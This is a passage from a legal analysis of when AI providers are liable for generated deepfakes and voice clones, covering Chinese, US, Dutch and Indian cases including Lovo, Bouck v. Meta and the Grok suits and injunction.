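In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to obtain expert opinions on the technology (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*) and held another in May. On 3 December 2026 it changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but kept both sentences. Beijing News describes the judgment as final. Neither newspaper reports why the court changed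 the offence.

Both courts held the developers responsible for producing text that a language model had written in reply to users. But these were criminal courts, and they ruled after proof that the developers had deliberately made such text possible, so their conclusion is of limited use against a provider that merely failed to prevent it.

### What the courts weigh

None of these courts applied a fixed list of factors, but they relied on similar considerations. A provider is more likely to be held responsible when its tool is more specialised. Courts ruled for the provider of the general chatbot, which had many ordinary uses, but against the operators of the fake-post tool and Alien Chat, which offered the harmful output as a main feature.

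Courts also weigh encouragement heavily. The bookkeeping app recommended the celebrity to other users, the Hangzhou platform displayed Ultraman on its homepage, and Alien Chat ranked its characters. The Hangzhou platform and Alien Chat also rewarded people for contributing. A generator can run without any of these features, so it is hard for a company that adds them to argue that it only responded to what users wanted.

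A company may actually know, as Companies A and B did in *Yin*, or a judge may infer knowledge from the facts. The judges in Hangzhou inferred it from Ultraman's fame and the homepage. That inference would rarely help Holt against a service where a stranger uploaded a sample of her voice, because nobody at the company would recognise her. She would usually need to send a complaint first.

Courts expect more care from a company that profits, but profit alone does not establish fault. The Hangzhou platform's membership fees counted against it, but Company C owed no damages even though it offered Yin's voice in its own business.

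The measures available to the company can decide a close case. The two add-on platforms had similar functions, but only the Shanghai platform had a working complaints mechanism before the dispute. A voice-cloning provider could ask the user to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud and compare the recording with the uploaded sample. This would stop most people from cloning someone else's voice, but it would also turn away a studio with a lawful licence unless the provider offered another way to prove consent.

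Suppose one voice service has a public gallery of celebrity clones, ranks them by popularity and pays the people who upload them. Another keeps clones private, checks who is speaking and answers complaints within a day. If a user of each service clones the same famous actor, a Chinese court following these cases could hold the first service liable before anyone complained. The second would probably be liable only if it ignored the actor's complaint.

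### The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions* on AI disputes (2026), 24 articles of guidance for courts at every level. China has no general AI statute, so the *Opinions* explain how to apply existing laws.

Article 3 confirms that liability normally requires fault. A court may apply strict liability, or presume fault, only where a statute provides for it. Judges should consider how the system is used, how autonomous and transparent it is, how much harm it could do, and how well the user could foresee and control the harm. They should also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent infringement and what was technically possible.

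Under Article 4, using someone's voice without consent as training material to generate a recognisable synthetic voice infringes that person's rights. For faces, the wording also requires someone to use or publish the resulting image. A company that clones a voice may therefore infringe before anybody hears it in public.

Under Article 7, a provider whose system generates infringing content is liable if it fails to act promptly after receiving a notice that includes preliminary evidence and the claimant's identity. A user who deliberately induces the content is liable, and the provider may also be liable if it does not respond to the notice. The required measures include stopping the generation of the content and blocking the relevant instructions, so deleting one file would not always be enough.

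According to CCTV News (2026), Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said the reason for waiting until a complaint is that outputs depend on training data, model settings and users' instructions, and are too numerous for a provider to predict and check each one.

Article 7 fits the chatbot in Liang's case better than it fits the bookkeeping app. If judges read it as the only way to hold a provider liable, a company could organise the copying of celebrities and still wait for complaints before acting. This would conflict with Article 3, under which courts consider a provider's preventive measures, and with Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers infringement a service should have known about. Article 7 is better read as protecting providers that did not invite the infringement. A provider that had itself made "Warm Female 3" from Holt's recordings would fall under Article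 4 and could not demand a notice first.

The guidance also helps claimants get evidence. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about its training data, training process and how the model works, according to China Youth Daily (2026). The guidance also restates the existing rule against a party that withholds documents or electronic data without good reason. Under another rule, a court may excuse an open-source developer that published code modules for free and disclosed their functions and security risks. The published explanations do not make clear whether this would cover the developer of an open-weight voice model.

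### Whether the industry sets its own standard

One objection to the Hangzhou chatbot ruling is that if a provider only has to take the measures usual in its industry, companies can keep the standard low by all doing little.

Suppose that checking a speaker's identity costs a voice service 3 yuan per clone. One clone in 1,000 is used for a fraud that costs the victim 10,000 yuan, so the average harm is 10 yuan per clone. If the check prevents half of the frauds, it saves 5 yuan of harm for 3 yuan. But the service pays for the check while the savings go to strangers, so no service introduces it. A court would then find every service careful if it compared them with usual practice, but would find them all at fault if it considered what was possible at a reasonable price.

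In 1932 a US federal appeals court dealt with this problem when it held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Chinese courts have not gone as far as the objection assumes. The Hangzhou judges applied the industry standard to accuracy, in a case about a wrong answer that had harmed nobody. They expected stricter review of illegal content, and an unauthorised sexual image of a real person is much closer to that category than to a mistake about a campus. They also looked at whether the company had completed the security filing that the state requires. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG expects courts to rely increasingly on regulations and national standards to decide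 what is reasonable.

In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, the court compared the platform's conduct before the lawsuit with what it managed afterwards, not with what other platforms did. Article 3 of the *Opinions* likewise refers to what was technically possible, which a judge can assess even if no company has done it. People's Court Daily (2026), the court system's newspaper, reports that during the drafting the Supreme People's Court's judicial committee said judges should restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety.

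The objection is stronger against the Medusa ruling. A complaints form and a few clauses in a user agreement cost almost nothing, and they do not prevent a user from training an add-on on anyone's face. If courts regularly accept them as sufficient, platforms will have little reason to do more, and the victim will have to find the images before the platform does anything. After the *Opinions* appeared, Cheng Zijiao, a commentator for Beijing News, asked what standard courts would use for "necessary measures". The guidance lists examples but does not set a minimum.

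A claimant who argues that a provider should have done more will therefore need evidence that more was possible. The easiest evidence is that a competitor already checks speakers' identities, or that a provider began to do so after a lawsuit. If no company has tried this, the claimant may have to pay an expert to show that a check would work and what it would cost, and the provider holds most of the data the expert would need.

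## The view that the provider is itself the maker of the output

An American claimant who cannot prove that a provider was careless can argue that the provider made the fake and the user only ordered it. If she is right, Section 230 does not protect the provider. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information is a provider of it, so a company can lose its protection even if a user helped create the same picture. The claimant must still prove a wrong under some other law. A group of investors who sued Meta got past Section 230 but lost at that step.

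### Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman

In 2019 and 2020, the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage each got work from an anonymous account on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. Both clients were acting for the voice-generator company Lovo. Sage's client told her the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay internal. Lehrman's client told him his were for research and promised, when he asked, not to use the scripts for anything else. Sage earned $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

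In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose AI narrator sounded just like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was offering clones of their voices, his as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo told their lawyer that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings with permission, that sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices. The actors say that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, that customers may have used it in hundreds of thousands of projects, and that both voices stayed available.

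The claimants sued Lovo in the federal court for the Southern District of New York in May 2024. On 10 July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken, in his *Opinion and Order* (2025), allowed part of the case to continue. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimants' account is true and decides only whether it would entitle them to anything, so Oetken made no finding against Lovo and did not order it to pay.

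The main surviving claim was under New York's Civil Rights Law, the statute applied in *Welch*. Lovo pointed out that the state legislature had added a rule on digital replicas of dead performers, and argued that it must have meant to exclude living people. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so the legislature didn't need to add a rule for the living. He saw no reason to treat voices differently. The invented names didn't help Lovo either, since otherwise any company could escape the statute by renaming the person it had copied. Mara Holt could use that point about names against the provider of "Warm Female 3".

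Lovo also disputed that anyone would recognise the actors. Oetken thought the actors had easily alleged enough, because people in the trade had signed declarations saying they recognised the voices, and Lovo had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from real voices. He did not ask whether the general public knew Lehrman, the issue on which the voice actor in Chengdu lost.

Oetken's ruling on the filing deadline is the most useful support for the view that providers make the output. A claimant under section 51 must sue within a year of first publication, and Lovo had publicised the voices well before the May 2023 cutoff. However, a new publication restarts the one-year period. Oetken reasoned that a clone, unlike a photograph or an old commercial, keeps producing new recordings, and he let the claim proceed so that the actors could look for evidence of recent ones. He did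 not distinguish here between clips that Lovo generated and clips that its customers generated.

Oetken also let the contract claims proceed, accepting that the Fiverr messages could amount to a written contract limiting Lovo's use of the recordings. Fiverr's standard terms would not have protected Lovo, because they exclude advertising from the basic rights in a voice-over and Lovo admitted it had not paid for more. The actors could also sue under New York's consumer-protection statutes. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in the voices, but a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement could himself be liable to Lehrman. According to the judge, subscribers had received a product worth less than Lovo promised, and the actors had lost customers to it.

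Oetken dismissed most of the other claims. Federal trademark law protects a voice only if buyers use it to identify where something comes from, and the actors' voices were what they sold. He compared the case to an earlier one about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth, in which the pictures showed the calendar's contents, not its publisher. He added that trademark law does not require intent, so the actors' theory would let them sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. He dismissed the fraud claim because it repeated the contract claim and lacked a recoverable loss. The claims for unjust enrichment and conversion failed because New York's statute replaces them. In Berlin, by contrast, Manfred Lehmann won on unjust enrichment.

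### Why copying a voice is not copyright infringement

Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, copyright in a sound recording covers only the sounds captured in it, not a separate recording of other sounds, even if they imitate the original. Suppose Sage recorded the sentence "The sale ends on Sunday" and a Lovo subscriber has Sally Coleman read "Our clinic opens at nine". The second recording contains none of the sounds in the first, however similar the voices are. Oetken therefore dismissed the claim over the clones' output. He also dismissed the claim that Lovo had helped its subscribers infringe, since they had copied no recording. He did not decide whether a clone that reproduces an entire recording exactly would infringe.

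The rule predates AI and protects anyone who records an imitation of a well-known performer, so Bette Midler had to rely on a right in her identity.

The actors had more success with claims about their real recordings. Sage alleged that Lovo had played part of hers alongside the clone in a presentation to investors, then posted the presentation on YouTube. This claim of ordinary copying survived. The actors also objected to Lovo's training its model on their recordings. Training usually involves copying files, so it can infringe copyright whatever the model later produces, but the actors did not explain in their complaint what training is. Oetken dismissed this claim and allowed them to rewrite it.

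The plaintiffs filed a new complaint, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim, according to *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026) and earlier posts on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Judge Oetken had set a hearing for 16 June 2026, but on 27 May Lovo's lawyers filed a *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) announcing that the company had entered Chapter 7, the American procedure for liquidating a business. A Chapter 7 filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor, and Oetken stayed the case the next day.

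Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate apparently includes little or nothing for the actors' claims. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing. Unless the bankruptcy court lets the suit resume, nobody will decide whether Lovo broke the law.

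Even as a statement of principle, the ruling goes less far than claimants might like. Lovo had hired the speakers and built, named and advertised the clones, so a court could hold it liable for selling the voices without calling it the maker of every clip. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer uploads a stranger's voice to a service. Compensation under section 51 does not depend on knowledge, so if a court held that the provider "uses" every voice its customers upload, the provider would have to pay for each unauthorised clone, however careful it had been. If only the customer uses the voice, the provider would owe nothing under that section. Oetken did not have to choose between these readings, because Lovo itself had picked Lehrman and Sage.

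### Bouck v. Meta

Oetken did not discuss Section 230, and Lovo could hardly have argued that voices it had cloned itself were someone else's content. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for the Northern District of California had to address that question in *Bouck v. Meta*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) describes the claimants as investors who had clicked on advertisements that showed well-known business figures, including the television investor Kevin O'Leary, promoting a private investment group. The investors say that fraudsters used such groups to push up the price of a low-priced Chinese stock and then sold their own shares.

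The claim against Meta depended on Advantage+ Creative, a tool that uses generative AI to improve customers' advertisements. On 24 March 2026 Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. In passages quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Seeborg describes a customer who tells the tool he wants to promise enormous weekly returns and gets back a batch of advertisements that combine his words with text, pictures and video selected by the tool. Seeborg wrote that the fraudsters had supplied the inspiration, but that the added language "is still the creation of Meta". This was again a pleading-stage ruling, so the investors had only alleged that the tool wrote the false statements.

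Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's argument that it did not know about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. He thought even a quick look would have made anyone suspicious, and that Meta had chosen to leave the review to software. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that the judge never properly considered when a company knows what its machines have processed. The objection is fair, since the answer will affect every provider that screens prompts automatically.

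On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case against Meta, *Suddeth*. John Suddeth and Sara Perkins are financial advisers in Florida whose likenesses fraudsters had used in similar advertisements. They argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the fakes to more people. Seeborg held that the alleged conduct only helped distribute the advertisements, through tools that were "content neutral on their own", and that Section 230 protected it. The investors who had believed the fakes could continue their case because they had made different allegations against Meta. The advisers amended their complaint, and Meta moved to dismiss it in May. The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) described the motion as still undecided in August.

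A 1998 federal law bars most state-law class actions based on false statements connected with the purchase of securities. Meta argued that the law applied because, if it had helped write the advertisements as the investors said, they were suing over Meta's own false statements. Seeborg agreed and dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026, eleven weeks after the investors' earlier success. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason.

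The June ruling did not withdraw Seeborg's statements about Section 230, but the March decision binds no other court, and the investors gained nothing from it. A person whose face appeared in such an advertisement would avoid the securities problem, because she would be suing over her likeness, not shares she had bought. But she would have to show that Meta's tool had generated the likeness. If the fraudsters uploaded a finished deepfake and the tool only wrote a catchier headline, her complaint would resemble the one that failed in *Suddeth*.

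### Whether a generator is a neutral tool

Meta's position has a long history in the Ninth Circuit. In 2003 the appeal court considered a fake dating profile of an actress that an unknown person had created partly from a website's multiple-choice answers. The court held that the site was immune because the user had chosen the answers. In 2008 it refined the rule in a case about the housing site Roommates.com, holding that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The judges gave the example of an editor, who stays protected after correcting a user's spelling but not after deleting "not" from a sentence saying that a man did not steal a painting.

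A provider can argue from these cases that its generator handles every request the same way and that only the user chose the victim. It can add that if responding to a user's input were enough to make a company the author, the makers of word processors and photo editors could be liable too.

The comparison with a word processor holds only for some fakes, because a generator can add unlawful content of its own. If a user uploads a recording of a woman's voice and types a sentence falsely accusing her employer of theft, and the employer sues for defamation, the provider has a good case for protection because everything false in the clip came from the user. At the other extreme, a nudify tool takes a lawful photograph and generates the nudity itself. Holt's case is closer to the nudify tool, because the freelancer typed a harmless script and the provider supplied the voice, which is the only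 thing Holt objects to.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this *Bouck* settles. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call the ruling unprecedented because no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created an unlawful advertisement through its AI tool. They read it as covering text and images that the algorithm selected without the user explicitly asking for them. Under that limit, a provider sued over a sexual deepfake would, oddly, have a better defence the more precisely the user had described what he wanted. Goldman suggests a broader reading, on which Section 230 protects output that repeats existing material word for word but not output that is new. That reading would leave providers of voice and image generators with little protection, because nearly everything those tools make is new.

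Seeborg could also draw on a 2024 decision in the same court, in which the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his likeness. According to the law firm Finnegan, the judge refused Meta immunity because its tools had shaped how the advertisements looked and made them more engaging. If that is enough to defeat immunity, a company that generates the entire picture has an even weaker claim to it. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect companies for what their chatbots create. Their later opinions do not bind judges, but the wording of the definition supports their view.

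### The Grok class action in California

The suits over xAI's Grok test the theory on more serious facts. Grok is built into the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group. Users could tag Grok under a photograph and ask for an edit, and it would post the result publicly as a reply. X first offered this to paying subscribers, then opened image generation to everyone in December 2025. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, the claimants' lawyers say Grok then produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors, until xAI restricted the feature again on 8 January 2026.

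The first claimant, using the name Jane Doe, sued xAI in San José on 23 January. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes Grok as a product that undresses women and girls in deepfakes. The suit is a proposed class action, in which she seeks to represent everyone in the same position, but the court has not yet approved the group. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports the allegation that xAI knew of the danger, left out safeguards and chose to profit from the demand for such images.

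By the end of July there were four claimants. Three of them, including a man from New Jersey, say that they posted ordinary photographs of themselves on X in early January and soon found altered versions that Grok had published. Each complained to X. The fourth, a woman from South Carolina, says that her father used Grok to turn photographs of her as a child into sexual images. Nobody shared those images on X. Her claim is the better test of whether the provider is itself the maker of the output, because xAI's only contribution was to generate them.

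Nearly everything the court has decided so far concerns procedure. xAI asked it to make the claimants use their real names. Kim reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026) that Judge P. Casey Pitts refused on 30 July because he found their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable. The company also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings and moved to Texas, where X's terms of service have required users to sue since November 2024. It said the three X users had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of the new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up pages, and that the man from New Jersey had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes.

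On 28 September Pitts declined to pause or transfer the suit, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In August another San José judge turned down a similar request in a privacy case about Grok's terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* explains that the sign-up page and chat screen did not show those terms clearly enough to form a contract.

In a further proposed class action, filed in California in August, the claimant alleges that xAI feeds abusive images made by Grok back into its training, as Law360 reports in *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she proved that, xAI would have selected the material that taught Grok to produce more such images, which would considerably weaken the neutral-tool defence. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on whether the claims in either California suit are legally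 sufficient.

### St. Clair's suit and xAI's suit against her

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with xAI's owner, Elon Musk, sued the company in New York in January 2026. She told Fortune (2026) that X users had been using Grok to turn pictures from her profile into sexual images. Her complaint also covers pictures from her childhood. According to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026), xAI moved the case from state to federal court, where the judge denied her request for an immediate order against the company. The judge also asked why the case should not go to Texas.

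xAI sued her in a federal court in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. St. Clair asked the Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, to throw out what she called "jurisdictional bullying". In New York she was losing the same argument. The judge there decided to transfer her case, and in July he refused to suspend the transfer while she asked an appeal court to prevent it. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that he thought she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed. On 10 August xAI urged O'Connor to keep its own suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

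No court is reported to have ruled on whether xAI wronged her. The countersuit could affect other victims, because someone who has an X account and sues near home may have to defend a second case in Texas. The woman from South Carolina does not face that risk from X's terms, since nobody alleges that she uses X.

### Grok as a defective product

Claimants can also accept that users asked for the images but argue that xAI should have designed Grok differently. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has said that Grok is not a reasonably safe product. Under the usual American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Misuse by customers does not defeat such a claim if the company should have foreseen it. For Grok, the alternative could be a system that refuses to undress a real person in an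 uploaded photograph but still changes the background or the colour of a coat.

The place of trial can affect what a claimant must prove. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer design was technically and economically feasible and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. Under a 2013 Supreme Court decision, when a case is transferred under a valid forum-selection clause, the new court does not apply the first court's choice-of-law rules, so St. Clair may have to meet the stricter Texas test. xAI holds the evidence she would need about Grok's filters and their cost.

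The January restriction helps claimants, but less than it would in China. The Hangzhou court treated the controls that the Ultraman platform added late as proof that the platform could have acted sooner. Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but she may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company denies that it was.

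xAI's general answer is that the user is responsible, a position that failed in Amsterdam and that the company took again in July 2026 when it sued a user, as Techdirt reported in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). A defective-design claim meets part of that answer, because it concerns what xAI did before any user typed a request. For the same reason it may avoid Section 230. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a driver's speed, since their complaint was about the filter's design and not about anything their sons had posted.

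The first of two remaining obstacles is whether Grok is a product. The Hangzhou judges in Liang's case classed a chatbot as a service. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed her ruling.

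The other obstacle is that product liability developed for people physically injured by machines and medicines, and it mostly compensates bodily injury and property damage. Jane Doe's injury is humiliation and fear. Judges could extend the doctrine, or a claimant could also plead negligence or invasion of privacy, which would bring back the argument about who invaded the claimant's privacy. Legislators can avoid the difficulty by prohibiting the service itself, as Minnesota has done with a law that xAI tried and failed to block, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

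## The view that the provider must disable the function, whoever is at fault

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court to stop Grok from undressing people who had not agreed to it. It claimed no damages and represented no named victim. Five weeks later, on 26 March 2026, the court ordered this for people living in the Netherlands. The request was narrower than those of Jane Doe and Ashley St. Clair, who will get nothing from xAI until a court decides that the company wronged them.

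Supporters of this view want courts to order the company that runs a generator to disable the function because the company can do so before fault is settled. Such an order also protects people whose photographs nobody has altered yet. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the Dutch ruling the first in Europe to bind an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent.

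### Three months of restrictions

On or around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X could have Grok edit pictures posted there. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) describes how easy this was, with a button on any image that led from X to Grok and another in Grok that put the result on X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. The estimate counts sexualised images, a wider category than nudes, so The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines* overstates the finding by referring to millions of nude images.

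The companies then introduced restrictions. They say that filters have refused requests for sexual images of children since 4 January. On or around 9 January they limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that its journalists could still make such videos from photographs of fully clothed women and post them on X without any sign of moderation. The companies say that stronger safeguards took effect worldwide on 20 January.

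Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop, and received no answer. Offlimits (2026) argued that Dutch law already prohibited such images and that somebody had to enforce it. According to Jahangir, it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 19 February it asked the court for an urgent hearing. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed nonconsensual sexual images of real people or sexual images of children.

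### The test of 9 March

On 9 March, after meeting those lawyers, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man to Grok and obtained a sexualised video of him. Grok did not check whether he had agreed. Offlimits also obtained images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. It sent examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

One successful test mattered so much because the companies had claimed that such images were impossible, not just rare. They had also told the judge that nobody could technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance, which contradicted that claim. As the companies described them, the January measures covered Grok within X and on its website, but apparently not the separate Grok app. The companies said that Grok within X had refused when they repeated Offlimits' requests, but the judge did not think this removed the doubt. They had also never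 tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because making such images is illegal.

No provider can be sure that its filter stops the worst requests if it cannot lawfully test them. The judge held this against these companies because they had claimed to be sure anyway.

The evidence had other weaknesses. The judgment does not record how many attempts Offlimits made before it got the video, so the test shows that the filter could fail but not how often. It does not identify the man either. If he volunteered for the test, the video did not wrong him, but Grok would have treated a photograph of an unwilling stranger the same way. The judge also stressed that the test succeeded on the day the companies sent their denial, although the judgment's list of facts dates that letter three days earlier. The mistake hardly matters, because the companies repeated the denial at the hearing.

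### Two legal grounds

For images of real people, the judge relied on the General Data Protection Regulation. The companies did not dispute that Grok has to process a person's data to alter a photograph of them. Processing it to undress the person without consent breaks the Regulation. The judge treated xAI as a data controller based on the company's own European privacy policy. Jahangir places the ruling within the framework of the *Russmedia* judgment on online marketplaces, but the Amsterdam judge did not mention that case.

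This ground does not cover every sexual image of a child, because a generated child may not be a real person with personal data. For those images the judge turned to Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, the general provision on wrongful acts, which also covers breaches of unwritten standards of proper behaviour. Helping people generate sexual images of children breaches those standards. The judge did not decide whether the images of the girl were illegal, since nobody can establish the age of a fictional person, and found it enough that users could evidently test the limits.

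Offlimits, a foundation, could bring both claims because Dutch law lets a non-profit organisation sue to protect the shared interests of others. The requirements are lighter when the organisation seeks no damages, so Offlimits did not have to name the people it represented.

### Paragraph 4.21

xAI's main defence was that the user generates the image and only uses Grok as a tool. The judge answered in paragraph 4.21 that, even if xAI was not liable for the images, this "does not preclude a court injunction". xAI controls what Grok can do, which makes it "the appropriate party to prevent the generation and dissemination of unlawful images". The judge therefore did not have to decide whether xAI was also liable for the images, alongside the users who made them.

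European copyright law works in a similar way. Since 2001, EU countries have had to let copyright owners seek orders against intermediaries whose services other people use to infringe. Courts have used that power to make internet access providers block pirate sites, without having to find the providers at fault. The Amsterdam judge reasoned similarly and called xAI an "internet intermediary", but did not cite this rule.

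The access-provider label fits awkwardly, because Grok makes the image itself instead of transmitting files that other people made. But the order does not depend on the label. If xAI makes the output, as the American claimants argue, a court has even more reason to order it to stop.

The judgment is also less neutral about fault than paragraph 4.21 suggests. One paragraph earlier, the judge found it plausible that the companies were contributing unlawfully to a climate of abusive behaviour online. The English version on Offlimits' website adds "culpably", but the Dutch word in the Amsterdam District Court's *Uitspraak kort geding Offlimits Grok* is *toerekenbaar*, which means the conduct can be attributed to the companies. Under Dutch law, attribution can rest on fault, a statute or generally accepted views. A later court could therefore read the order as resting partly on xAI's own wrongdoing,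 which would make it a weaker precedent against a provider that had done its best.

Unlike the order that Eckart von Hirschhausen won against Meta in Frankfurt, which requires Meta to find copies of a fake that someone has already reported, this order requires xAI to prevent images that do not exist yet. xAI can do that only by checking every request to edit a picture or by dropping the function. EU law forbids general monitoring obligations, and the judge did not discuss whether this order imposes one. It probably does not, because the prohibition concerns information that a service transmits or stores for others, and Grok already has to analyse each request to answer it.

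### What the three companies have to do

The first prohibition bars xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with a function that wholly or partly undresses people who live in the Netherlands and have not expressly consented. The second bars it from producing, distributing, offering or possessing in the Netherlands sexual images of children that are illegal under Dutch law. xAI must also tell Offlimits in writing that it has complied, and how. Jahangir reports a deadline of ten working days for this, but the judgment sets none.

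X Internet Unlimited Company, based in Ireland, operates X in Europe, and X Corp. operates it in most of the rest of the world. Neither company may offer Grok as part of X while xAI is in breach. The judge included them because Grok and X are so closely connected that an image made in one is easily shared in the other, and because neither company had shown that X did more to stop the images than Grok did.

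X Corp. has a narrower duty than the Irish company. It must stop offering Grok only while xAI is breaching the first prohibition, which protects residents of the Netherlands. The judge reasoned that a Dutch resident suffers the harm at home even if the image circulates abroad. But a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over images of fictional children distributed outside the Netherlands.

Each company owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day, or part of a day, on which it disobeys the order, up to €10 million, a limit it would reach after 100 days. The judgment sets this cap for each company, so the three could owe €30 million in total, although Offlimits's published summary mentions only one cap. The companies also had to pay €2,226.57 in legal costs.

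This is an interim ruling at first instance. *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) suggests that it could set a precedent in Europe, but it binds no other court, and a full trial could end differently. The companies had four weeks to appeal, until 23 April, and the order applied immediately even if they did. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), a summary published that May, mentions no appeal. By early December there were no reports of an appeal, a written confirmation from xAI or any penalty payment.

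The lack of reports does not show that xAI has obeyed the order. A Dutch penalty falls due automatically when a company breaks an order, but the claimant has to detect the breach and collect the money, and the claim lapses after six months unless the claimant acts to preserve it. To detect a breach, Offlimits would have to keep testing Grok, and it faces the same legal obstacle as xAI in testing for images of children.

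### Singers against voice tools in Bombay

Indian judges had already issued orders against the makers of voice tools. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures*, the Bombay High Court considered AI services that let users convert any text or recording into the voice of Singh, one of India's best-known film singers. On 26 July 2024 Justice R.I. Chagla held, at a preliminary stage, that offering such a tool without a celebrity's permission violates the celebrity's personality rights. The judge thought the tools threatened Singh's career and that people with worse purposes could also use them. The court temporarily barred the defendants from using Singh's voice and other features of his identity.

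In *Asha Bhosle v. Mayk*, Justice Arif Doctor adopted the same reasoning on 29 September 2025. Bhosle, who had recorded film songs since the 1940s, accused the American company Mayk and other defendants of offering AI versions of her voice. The court again ordered the defendants to stop. Both orders were interim and neither awarded damages.

Chagla and Doctor found that offering the tool was itself wrongful, so it did not matter which user had made which song. In that respect they went further than the Amsterdam judge, who did not decide whether xAI was liable for the images. But each Bombay order protects only the singer who sued. A company can obey one by deleting a voice called "Arijit Singh" from its menu and leaving every other voice in place. The reasoning also depends on the singer's celebrity, so it would give Mara Holt little help. The Dutch data-protection ground covers everyone,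 and a recording of Holt's voice is personal data just as a photograph is.

A Dutch judge who followed paragraph 4.21 could order the provider to delete "Warm Female 3", or to check consent before building a clone, without banning voice cloning, which has many lawful customers.

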